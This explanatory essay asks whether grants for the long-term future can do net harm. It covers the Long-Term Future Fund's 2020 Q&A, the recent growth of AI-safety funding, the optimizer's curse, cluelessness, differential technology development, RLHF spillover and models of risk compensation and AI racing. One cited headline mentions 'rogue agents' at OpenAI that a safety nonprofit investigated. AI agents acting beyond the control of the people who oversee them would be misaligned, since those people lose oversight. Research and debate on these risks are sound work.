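# Can funding large projects for the long-term future do net harm, and which projects can grow without depending on a few top researchers?

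## The question and why funders ask it

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The usual case for it is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, that their lives matter as much as ours, and that some of our choices affect whether and how they will live. Many longtermists therefore work on existential risks, which the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom define as threats to most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example. A commenter on the podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* points out that a disaster could destroy some of that potential but leave most of it intact. Ord's and Bostrom's definitions would exclude such a disaster, but a longtermist might still make preventing it the priority.

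Much of this work is funded by grants. A grantmaker collects money from donors, reads or seeks out proposals, and pays people to do research, train newcomers or advise governments. A company learns from its sales whether it made something people wanted. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe decades away gets very little such feedback, because if the catastrophe never comes, nobody can easily tell which grants helped, or whether any did.

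### What the Long-Term Future Fund heard in 2020

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is one of the EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds that grew out of effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. For four days in December 2020, the LTFF's managers took public questions in an online thread, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020). They said the fund aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, above all from advanced AI and pandemics, and to promote longtermist ideas. Five volunteers recommended its grants.

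One set of questions came from Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute who joined the fund as a guest manager in its next round. He had the impression that the managers thought many projects would be actively harmful to fund, and he asked which kinds. He also asked whether there was a systematic way to find projects that could use much more money. The opportunities he kept hearing about amounted to finding a few exceptionally talented researchers. He wanted to know about advertising that a funder could buy more of, or a sizeable organisation whose staff would not all need to be top researchers.

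The managers readily answered the first part, listing ways projects could do harm, from speeding up dangerous technology to dealing carelessly with policymakers. They had much less to offer on the second. Asya Bergal, one of the five, expected a lasting shortage of competent people who wanted to do this work and had no great idea for a scalable way around it.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants show why the second question arose. Its payout report *May 2021* (2021) lists $60,000 for a computer scientist to spend a year on independent AI alignment research, $5,280 for technical support on a podcast, and up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing at a new Cambridge laboratory. Bergman, in *Aaron Bergman's Quick takes*, found a median of $23,544 across 429 of the fund's grants up to the end of 2023. Each grant is a bet on a particular person or small team that somebody has to judge,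 so doubling the budget means finding and judging about twice as many people.

The fund was spending very little at the time. In the thread, the managers spoke of about $1.5 million a year. The payout report gives $1.4 million for 2020, and Bergal, in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), recalls an average of about $1.35 million for 2019 and 2020. The fund made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878, worth $9.1 million, in the year to March 2023. The average grant was roughly $38,000 in 2020 and $35,000 in the later year, so the sevenfold rise in spending came entirely from making more grants. Bergal writes that the part-time managers struggled to keep up.

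Somebody in the 2020 thread also asked what the managers would do with $1 billion if they could not pass it to other grantmakers. Oliver Habryka, another of the five, offered what he called really random guesses. He would start by giving at least $10 million each to the twenty people doing the best work, then put perhaps $100 million into online research forums and a similar sum into prizes for people who had already done great good. Grants of the fund's ordinary kind, scaled up, would take about $40 million over ten years, or 4 per cent of the total. He thought distributing the whole billion would take him at least a decade. His list seems to illustrate Gooen's point, since its first item is a small set of exceptional people.

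### The money since then

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in part of 2026.

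Comparing those sums with the LTFF's $1.4 million exaggerates the change, because Open Philanthropy was already a large funder in 2020 and the LTFF existed partly to make grants too small for it. The sixfold rise in Coefficient Giving's own AI commitments over two years is the fairer measure. Individual grants have also grown very large. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), the AI safety group Redwood Research received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That is nearly twice the $19.1 million that Bergman counted for all 429 LTFF grants.

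A commitment is a promise to a grantee that may be paid out over several years, which matters when adding up the figures. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, a record, according to its forum page, *Coefficient Giving*. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a figure of $2 billion for 2026 in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). About half of that is a single $1 billion allocation to GiveWell, which selects global health charities. Adding the AI and biosecurity commitments brings the total above $2 billion before counting animal welfare or any other cause. Multi-year commitments would explain the mismatch. The $1 billion for AI is separate from the $1 billion for GiveWell, though news reports make the two easy to confuse.

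Most of the money that funders now talk about has not yet become grants. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which the Associated Press, in a report published by KSL that month, valued at $112 billion at the listing price. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* (2026) gives about $150 billion, presumably from a later share price. Anthropic describes the pledges in its listing documents as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when to give the money or to whom. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

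The best-known forecast predates the listing. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up the philanthropic assets she expected from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees, and got $370 billion. If the holders pay out 10 per cent a year, that means $37 billion a year in new giving, and on her more generous assumptions about valuations and payout the figure approaches $100 billion. Berger, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), found the rough magnitude reasonable and compared it to five new Gates Foundations, but warned that both inputs depend on two volatile companies. The sum covers every cause the donors might choose, so it is not a forecast of money for long-term risks, although Berger does expect historically large increases in giving for AI safety.

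### How fast the money might arrive

The 10 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger at the *Asterisk* event, pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave a fairly steady 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. He blamed the legal vehicles more than the donors. A donor-advised fund is an account that gives its owner the full tax deduction on the day the money goes in, but the law sets no deadline for the money to reach a charity. The firm that runs the account earns fees on the balance, so it gains by keeping the money invested. Private foundations must pay out only 5 per cent a year. Anthropic's founders could meet their pledges in full by putting the money into either vehicle, even if most of it did not reach charities for years.

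A 5 per cent payout on Ransohoff's $370 billion would be $18.5 billion a year, and a 1.5 per cent payout about $5.6 billion. The lower figure is probably too low, because Reich's historical rate seems to describe giving out of private wealth, whereas Ransohoff's figure covers money that its owners have already marked for charity. Berger also replied that donor-advised funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average, four times the foundation minimum. Reich accepted that industry reports show roughly 15 to 20 per cent, but objected that nobody publishes the figures for individual funds, so the average could be high because a few owners empty their accounts quickly while many leave theirs untouched. The published evidence is not enough to settle the point.

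Reich also saw a reason to expect faster giving, because some of these donors believe that AI will transform the world within ten or twenty years. If they are right, there may be fewer problems left to spend money on by then, and the dangers of the transition will already have passed or done their harm. Donors who act on that belief would spend early. Berger concluded that anyone with money now should spend it faster, both to fill the best funding gaps before the new money arrives and to build organisations able to use that new money.

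### Returns, scale and harm

Whether more money can do much good depends on the marginal return, the good done by the next dollar. Donors more often see the average return, the total good done divided by the total spent, and the two can differ widely. One LTFF manager guessed in the 2020 thread that even organisations with no obvious shortage of money could produce 10 to 20 per cent more if they invested twice as much in their staff, for example by paying for assistants or homes near the office. Suppose such an organisation spends $1 million on staff and does 100 units of good. On that guess, a second million would add only 10 to 20 units. The average would still be 55 to 60 units per million, so a donor who relied on it would overestimate the good done by the second million at least threefold.

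Let *V(B)* be the good that a project does in a year on a budget *B*. The average return is *V(B)/B*, and the marginal return is the slope of *V* at *B*. A funder has a funding bar, the lowest expected return per dollar that it will accept. The project's absorptive capacity is the budget at which the slope falls to that bar. A scalable project is one whose slope stays above the bar when the budget grows many times over. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, looks fairly close to this. The Associated Press reports that its preparations for a surge in donations include a supply chain for the $15 phones on which recipients get their transfers. Gooen was asking whether any work on the long-term future is similarly scalable.

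Absorptive capacity therefore changes whenever the bar does, even if the project stays the same. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), GiveWell has already lowered its bar this year from 8 times its benchmark to 6, and Coefficient Giving has lowered its own from 2,000 times to 1,000. Lowering the bar can be sensible, because if much more money is coming, a dollar saved for later will probably go to a weaker project than one the funder is turning down today. But a funder that keeps lowering its bar gets closer to projects whose expected effect is around zero, where a modest error in the estimate is enough to hide a negative effect.

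A project does net harm when it leaves people worse off than if it had never been funded. Suppose a funder pays $1 million for a course that teaches city officials how to respond to an epidemic. The course would do net harm if, for example, the officials dropped a sound plan for a faulty one they learned there, and more people died in the next outbreak as a result. The grant could also disappoint without doing net harm. If the officials forget the course within a month, the money is wasted, but the city is as well prepared as it would have been anyway. If the course helps a little but spending the same million on air filters for hospitals would have saved more lives, the grant has an opportunity cost.

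In that last case, we compare the outcome with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant, including what other people would have done. If a better team was about to offer its own course but gave up when it heard about the grant, the funded course could leave the city worse off even if it was mildly useful.

A funder has to decide before it knows which of these will happen, so it needs to know the sign of the grant, meaning whether its expected total effect is positive or negative. Suppose the course has a 90 per cent chance of saving 10 lives and a 10 per cent chance of causing 200 deaths. The expected effect is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, a loss of 11 lives, although the course will most likely do good. If its effects grow in proportion to its budget, running it in ten cities increases the expected loss to 110 lives.

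## Judging whether a grant helps or harms

In the *Long-Term Future Fund* thread, Asya Bergal listed six kinds of project in answer to Gooen's question about net harm. The table gives them in her order, each with a question a funder could ask before funding it.

| Kind of project | Question for the funder |
|---|---|
| It speeds up a risky technology without speeding up safety work even more | Who else could use the results, and for what? |
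| Its team takes over a topic or a coordinating role and does worse than the next team would have | Who would do this if the applicant did not, and how soon? |
| It deals carelessly with policymakers, who then avoid longtermists or make bad decisions that are hard to reverse | What happens if the advice is wrong? |
| It builds a movement but gives a bad first impression of longtermists | Whom will newcomers meet first? |
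| It risks controversy or bad press | Who else would share the blame? |
| It "poisons the well", so that a failed first attempt makes the next one harder | Could somebody else try again afterwards? |

Her example of the last kind was outreach to high-school pupils. If a large effort went badly, parents would be much less willing to accept a later one.

Most of these harms come from doing reasonable things badly, so a funder can avoid many of them by backing competent people. Speeding up a risky technology is the exception, because a more capable team will speed it up more. The harms also fall mainly on people outside the project, such as a better team that gave up its plans or an adviser whom officials now refuse to meet. A grantee's progress report is therefore unlikely to reveal them.

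The epidemic course for city officials could do harm even though it involves no risky technology and recruits nobody to a movement. It could displace a better course or spread a faulty plan, and if it wasted the officials' week, they might refuse to attend anything similar. A funder could call other training providers and ask an epidemiologist to read the syllabus, which would cost little compared with a $1 million grant.

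Bergal added that she did not think most projects would be harmful. She thought teams that keep out better ones were fairly rare, and mostly a worry in policy and movement-building. She saw the shortage of projects with a real chance of success as a much bigger limit. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher and another of the fund's managers, estimated that caution about serious harm affected less than 10 per cent of its decisions, though the share was higher in community building, biosecurity and policy.

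Gooen thought the worry about second-best teams was a warning sign. Companies often put together an imperfect team because speed matters, and move its members elsewhere if it fails. He thought people expect a charity never to close, so funders have to be very sure before they start one. He preferred larger organisations that could open and close projects internally. Bergal agreed, and suggested a financial safety net for people who wind a project down, although she recognised that it could create bad incentives. If they are right, some of the harm depends on how hard a project is to stop, which a funder can influence through the terms of the grant.

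### Putting numbers on harm and benefit

A checklist finds possible harms but does not weigh them against the benefits. Suppose a grant has a 50 per cent chance of no effect, a 40 per cent chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and a 10 per cent chance of raising it by 0.05 points. The expected change in risk, in percentage points, is

0.4 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 0.05 = +0.001.

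The grant is four times as likely to help as to harm, but it raises the risk on average because the possible harm is five times as large as the possible benefit. In general, if the good outcome has probability *p* and size *b*, and the bad one has probability *q* and size *h*, a grant does good in expectation only when *p/q* is greater than *h/b*.

If the chance of harm falls to 5 per cent and the chance of no effect rises to 55, the expected change becomes 0.4 × (−0.01) + 0.05 × 0.05 = −0.0015, so the same grant lowers the risk. The grant raises the risk once the chance of harm exceeds 8 per cent, and few grantmakers could distinguish an 8 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one.

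A funder can still use the calculation to see which changes to a project would matter most. With the first set of numbers, raising the chance of success by ten points, from 40 to 50 per cent, would bring the expected effect to zero, and so would lowering the chance of harm by two points. Dropping the riskiest part of the project may therefore be worth more than improving the rest.

The LTFF used a simpler method, in which its managers scored each proposal from −5 to +5, with 0 for no impact, and the average had to meet a threshold of 2.5. Gleave admitted that a score was less helpful than a detailed forecast. An average can also hide a disagreement about whether a grant would help or harm. Four scores of +4 and one of −3 average 2.6, which is enough to pass, even though one manager expects the grant to do harm. That manager may be mistaken, but may also be the only one of the five who knows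 the field. Gleave wanted to review past grants whose scores had varied widely, to learn whether the fund should rely more on consensus or support anything that excited a single manager.

### When a bigger budget changes the sign

Some projects do net good at one size and net harm at another. Suppose a project with a budget of *x* million dollars does 10√*x* units of good and *x* units of harm.

| Budget | Good | Harm | Net effect |
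|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| $25 million | 50 | 25 | +25 |
| $64 million | 80 | 64 | +16 |
| $100 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $144 million | 120 | 144 | −24 |

After *x* million dollars have been spent, the next million adds about 5/√*x* units of good and one unit of harm. Extra money therefore reduces the net good once spending passes $25 million, although the project as a whole does net harm only above $100 million. A funder who asked only whether the project was good overall would approve a $64 million budget, which produces 9 fewer net units than a $25 million one. A funder who required at least one net unit from each additional million would stop at $6.25 million. A $1 million trial would produce ten units of good for each unit of harm, so these limits would not be evident from its results.

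The harm per dollar never rises in this example. Harm overtakes the benefit only because the benefit levels off. This tends to happen when a project uses up something scarce. A programme that trains policy advisers and places them in ministries, for instance, would take the best applicants first, so the hundredth adviser would probably be weaker than the tenth but could give a minister equally damaging advice.

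In other cases the harm per dollar may also rise. Gleave said that some organisations benefit a lot from having to answer to donors, and warned that too much money can attract the wrong people. He compared this to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments.

But many harms do not grow with the budget. A botched first attempt that puts parents off school outreach may do most of its damage once. Suppose the harm is 20 units whatever the budget, and the benefit is still 10√*x*. The project then does net harm below $4 million and net good above it, so a small, cautious grant would be a mistake. Gleave also pointed out that large donors sometimes get increasing returns, for example by founding a new academic field. And when good and harm grow in the same proportion, as when the course expands from one city to ten, the project's size doesn't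 affect whether it does net good or net harm. For each harm on Bergal's list, a funder should ask whether it happens once per project or again with every meeting, adviser or advertisement.

### Why the best-looking grant disappoints

Funders compare many grants and pay for those that look best, which introduces a bias even if every estimate is honest. Grants that funders overestimate are more likely to be chosen, so the chosen grants tend to be worth less than their estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse*.

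The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and the analyst's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to overestimate the option that looks best by that much.

The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces the original figures, which came from a simulation with an error. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported.

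The curse can make a harmful grant look beneficial. If all three options have a true value of −0.5, so that funding any of them does harm, the highest estimate averages +0.35, and at least one option looks beneficial about two times in three. With thirty such proposals, the highest estimate averages about +1.5. A fund that attracts more applications will therefore see higher top estimates, even if none of the proposals is good.

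Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with what they call "disciplined skepticism". The funder starts with a prior, meaning a belief about how good such proposals usually are, and moves the estimate towards it. If the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, the formula is

adjusted estimate = *m* + *w*(*y* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

Here *y* is the raw estimate, *m* is the average true value of such proposals, *τ* is the standard deviation of their true values and *σ* is the standard deviation of the estimation error. Suppose *m* is 0 and *τ* is 1. For a speculative project with a *σ* of 2, the estimate gets a weight of one fifth, so +5 shrinks to +1. For a project that the funder understands well, with a *σ* of 0.5, the estimate gets a weight of four fifths, so +2 shrinks only to +1.6 and the project ranks above the speculative one.

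Shrinking an estimate towards zero can change its ranking but not its sign, while shrinking it towards a negative average can change both. For example, if the average proposal is worth −1, giving an estimate of +2 a weight of one fifth and the average a weight of four fifths produces −0.4.

A great deal therefore depends on the prior, and funders of long-term work have little to base one on. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which data on the whole group of options help to set the prior. A health funder can collect measured results from many programmes, very few of which made their patients sicker. Nobody has a comparable record for grants meant to improve the far future, so funders of those grants have to argue for a prior rather than estimate it from data.

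### Two priors about long-term projects

Gleave wrote in the thread that he starts out believing most projects will not improve the long-term future, because otherwise somebody would already have dealt with the biggest risks. An applicant needs substantial evidence to change his mind. He observed that this leads to decisions similar to those of a risk-averse funder who begins more optimistic.

His argument seems too quick, since thousands of projects could each help a little and still leave the biggest risks in place. He also acknowledged that the prior is hard to test. Testing it would require knowing how good the fund's rejected proposals would have been, and the fund hears only about those that someone else paid for. Gleave knew of no rejected grant that had turned out really well, but had not checked systematically.

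A prior of this kind protects a funder mainly against waste. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, once suggested a model for charities that could also do harm. It multiplies two uncertain quantities. The first represents whether the charity's effects are mostly good or mostly bad, and follows a normal distribution that is centred on zero or has a sizeable part below zero. The second represents the scale on which the charity operates. It is always positive and has a thick tail, so very large values are not especially rare.

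If these two quantities, *S* and *M*, are independent, the expected effect is the average of *S* times the average of *M*. If *S* averages exactly zero, the expected effect is zero at any scale. If a funder learns that a project will be ten times as influential as expected, this is excellent news under Gleave's prior, because his main doubt was whether the project would matter at all. In Shulman's model, the news multiplies the expected effect by ten, so if the average of *S* was slightly negative, the funder should now expect ten times the harm.

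Shulman's suggestion came up in a dispute about existential-risk charities. One critic argued that people cause the risk from AI, so money for some groups will increase it, and that adding up the benefits an organisation lists for itself doesn't show whether its overall effect is good or bad. Someone replied that even a biased list is evidence, sometimes against the charity. That seems right, since an organisation that can name only weak benefits when it is trying to impress a donor probably has no stronger ones. Still, a funder also needs a list of harms, preferably from someone who gains nothing from the grant.

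Gleave's prior seems more suitable for a typical small grant, such as a year's salary for somebody learning to do research, where the most likely bad outcome is that nothing comes of it. Shulman's is better for work that clearly has influence but could help or harm, which includes much of Bergal's list.

### Whether anyone can know the sign

All these methods assume that a funder can put some probability on the harms. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines a reason to doubt this in *Cluelessness* (2016). Even helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and which children they conceive, and those children affect everyone after them. We can't count on these effects to cancel out. If each one adds or subtracts a fixed amount at random, the total of *n* effects typically differs from zero by an amount that grows with √*n*. We therefore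 have almost no idea whether helping her will turn out better than walking past.

Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. We should give the two stories the same probability, so they cancel out when we compare expected values, and helping comes out better because it benefits the old lady.

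She worries more about what she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when we have some reason to think one action's indirect effects would be systematically better than another's, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Saving a child's life also changes the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Outside money for health care may also lead governments to provide less of their own. These arguments do not mirror each other as the two dictator stories do, so we cannot assume they cancel out. A bednet charity at least has a measured direct benefit to weigh against these effects, whereas most of the intended benefit of a grant aimed at the far future is itself indirect.

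One way to describe the predicament is to represent a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose again that a grant has a 40 per cent chance of lowering extinction risk, but the funder can say only that its chance of harm is between 5 and 10 per cent. The expected effect on extinction risk then ranges from a fall of 0.0015 points to a rise of 0.001 points. Greaves compares three rules for such cases. The first allows any option that no rival beats on every probability in the set, so the funder may either make the grant or refuse it. The second forbids any option that a rival beats on even one probability, so it forbids both. The third implies that there is no fact about which of the two is permissible, and she finds this the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

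Greaves also gives the best reply. Perhaps a rational person should just settle on a probability and calculate the expected value as usual. And if conflicting reasons with no agreed weights are enough to make us clueless, then we are equally clueless about taking a job, having children or raising taxes to pay for schools. Most people make those choices somewhat arbitrarily and do not consider themselves paralysed. Refusing a grant does not avoid the problem either, because keeping the money or giving it to someone else also has unknown long-run effects.

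I find the reply less persuasive for a funder than for a job-seeker, who can quit a bad job after a month.

A funder of work on the far future may never find out that a grant was a bad choice. The reply does show that vague probabilities alone don't prevent a funder from judging a grant. If the funder could narrow the chance of harm to between 1 and 4 per cent, every probability in that range would favour the grant.

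Other philosophers are more pessimistic. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that our evidence about the future is too poor to favour any action over another, whether we use calculations or informal best guesses. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which invites answers to DiGiovanni, says there has been little public response and no definitive critique.

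DiGiovanni also co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which offers a possible solution. It proposes that we set aside the consequences we are clueless about and base our decision on the rest. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) summarises one version, in which we leave out everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better and add up the effects on everyone else. The sum then includes the child under the bednet but not the unknown people of the distant future.

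The main objection is that bracketing can rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues answer that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices stops anyone from exploiting the circle. They also argue that bracketing favours work on near-term problems, which longtermists may find harder to accept than the logic.

### Whether lower extinction risk is good

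Even a grant that certainly made extinction less likely would do good only if human survival is good overall. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider whether it is in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They add up the welfare of all sentient beings and find that most of it, good or bad, lies in futures where humanity settles other planets. Such a future might spread happy people, but also farmed and wild animals, many of which may have lives full of suffering.

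Their simple extrapolation from today's world gives no stable answer. The future comes out positive if they weight each being by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals much more weight, since a creature with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth. They add that changing other low-confidence assumptions could flip the sign again.

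Their main reply is that powerful descendants will probably value some of the things we value, or things to which we are indifferent, and are very unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad. On average, then, their choices should make the future better by our standards. They also point out that much work against extinction makes smaller catastrophes less likely and encourages countries to cooperate. They conclude that this work is positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, though close to neutral on some.

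Pilz, Bergman and colleagues respond with reasons the value could be negative. The disagreement is partly moral, so more evidence may not resolve it. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness would see little value in a larger population, even a mostly happy one. The reply about future preferences is also weaker for beings with no power over their own lives, since people can cause enormous suffering through indifference, as factory farming shows.

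A simpler answer leaves out future generations. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, 7.6 billion people when the post appeared. If the danger falls within their lifetimes, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points prevents 760,000 early deaths in expectation. By the same calculation, the grant with a 10 per cent chance of harm, which raises the risk by 0.001 points on average, would cause 76,000 early deaths.

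## Harm by speeding up dangerous technology

Asya Bergal's list of harms begins with speeding up a risky technology. AI researchers usually distinguish capabilities work, which lets AI systems do more, from safety work, which makes them less likely to do damage. Few funders concerned with the long-term future pay for capabilities work on purpose, but they may still speed it up. A safety method can make a product more useful, a developer with a safer product can be tempted to take bigger risks, and money or publicity can bring in new competitors.

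### The order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, researchers would push ahead with vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He thought that nobody could reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast different technologies developed, and sometimes in what order.

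People can accept this principle and still disagree about what to slow. In his paper, Bostrom recommended reaching superintelligence early because it could help us survive other technologies, such as nanotechnology. Many people who use his principle today want to slow superintelligence.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and funders. It suggests looking for chances to change the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk. Safety technologies can help by modifying a risky technology, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies can protect people from it, and substitutes can replace it. The approach works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, which the paper finds is sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*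 (Sandbrink et al., 2024), names philanthropic funders among those who could use the approach.

Slowing a technology is usually harder than speeding up a rival one. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews past bans and finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and a single authority decides. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions, and when the technology is cheap to build. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which makes it easier to control, but the incentives to build it are very strong and its developers are in several countries.

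Applying the principle to a single grant means comparing how much sooner it would make the safety method and the danger arrive. If a project would bring a safety method forward by ten weeks and a dangerous AI system forward by two, the method would gain eight weeks on the danger, but every other safety project and every government drafting rules would lose two. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason this lost time matters, which is that safety researchers use today's AI systems in their work. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation before the next one replaces it. A grant could therefore do net harm even if its own method arrived well before the danger.

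### Safety research that improves the product

The best-known possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a step towards AI that does what people want. It also helped turn language models, which had only continued a piece of text, into assistants that companies could sell. In 2023, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that RLHF was probably the strongest example of technical safety research for which it was unclear whether the net effect was good or bad. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, defended the work that year and said he was not persuaded by the arguments that it had done harm.

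One general reason to expect this overlap is that, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, nobody can make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system, either as a product or to automate research. Difficulties with alignment may therefore slow progress in capabilities, and solving them would remove that obstacle. This gives AI companies an obvious reason to pay for such work themselves, so a charity that pays for it instead may add little to the safety work that would have happened anyway.

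Another LTFF manager, who worked for a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought people exaggerated the problem. Most of the big advances by people in the safety community came from those who were trying to advance capabilities. GPT-3, for example, was not a by-product of alignment research. The manager guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that helps by accident. If so, a $1 million safety grant advances capabilities about as much as $100,000 of capabilities research would, a trivial sum in this industry. The manager also knew people who were applying to capabilities teams at Anthropic because they could not find a secure job in safety, so refusing them a grant might speed up AI more than giving them one.

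The factor of ten is a guess about typical research, but the bigger risk is the rare result that proves as useful as RLHF. The 2025 and 2026 literature seems to offer arguments about this spillover but no measurements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that AI systems that carry out AI research could speed up both safety and capabilities work. Safety may gain less, because an automated researcher needs a way to tell whether an experiment succeeded, and safety is harder to measure. Funding general research tools in the hope that safety researchers will use them would probably help capabilities researchers more.

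### When safety invites more risk

Even research with no direct use in a product can change what developers do. If research makes a technology safer, the total risk still rises when use grows by a larger factor than the risk per unit of use falls. Suppose a technology carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster per unit of use, and research halves this to 5 per cent. If use then triples, the total risk rises to 15 per cent. If use doubles, the total stays at 10 per cent, and if use grows by half, it falls to 7.5 per cent. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, because the disaster can happen only once. The exact figure for tripled use is 14.3 per cent.)

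Economists call this risk compensation. In a classic 1975 paper, Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other activities found little or no such effect.

*Notes on risk compensation* works out when the offset could be more than complete. People outside an AI lab do an amount of safety work *S*, and the lab then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. The chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−*C*/*S*). If there is no disaster, the lab gets a payoff of *C* + *k*, where *k* measures how much better life without AI is than a disaster. If there is one, the lab gets nothing. The lab therefore maximises

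(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*),

which gives *C* = *S* − *k* when *S* is greater than *k*, and no deployment otherwise. The table sets *k* at 1 and assumes that capability has an upper limit of 3.

| Safety work *S* | Capability the lab chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 3 | 17% |

With little safety work, the lab deploys nothing and nobody is in danger. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile, which raises the risk. Once the lab reaches the limit on capability, it can't use further safety gains to increase capability, so the risk falls. Aviation followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But since flying became common, safety work has made each flight much less dangerous.

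The percentages depend on an invented formula, and the post's author expects compensation to be only partial in most real cases. A commenter added that AI developers were hardly holding back for safety at the time, so they had little caution to give up in response to safety work. The author largely agreed, but thought this had a good chance of changing. It may be changing now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. If companies slow down out of fear, a discovery that eases the fear could lead them to speed up again.

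### How competition changes the calculation

Competition gives developers a stronger reason to trade safety for speed. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled this with the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains in words. In the model, companies compete to build a powerful technology, and each chooses how much safety to give up for performance. Higher performance improves a company's chance of beating its rivals, but a disaster also hurts people who had no part in the choice. A safety discovery lets a company make its product safer at the same performance, or improve performance at the same risk.

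A stripped-down example shows why the discovery may achieve nothing. Let *n* identical companies compete for a fixed prize. Each company's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−total performance/*S*). Each company's best choice, given what the others do, is a performance of *S*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Total performance is then *S*(*n* − 1), so the risk of disaster is

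1 − e^(−(*n* − 1)).

With two companies, the risk is 63 per cent whatever the level of safety spending, *S*, because doubling *S* leads both companies to double their performance, which cancels the benefit. A single owner of both companies would keep performance as low as possible, because it would have no competitor to outdo.

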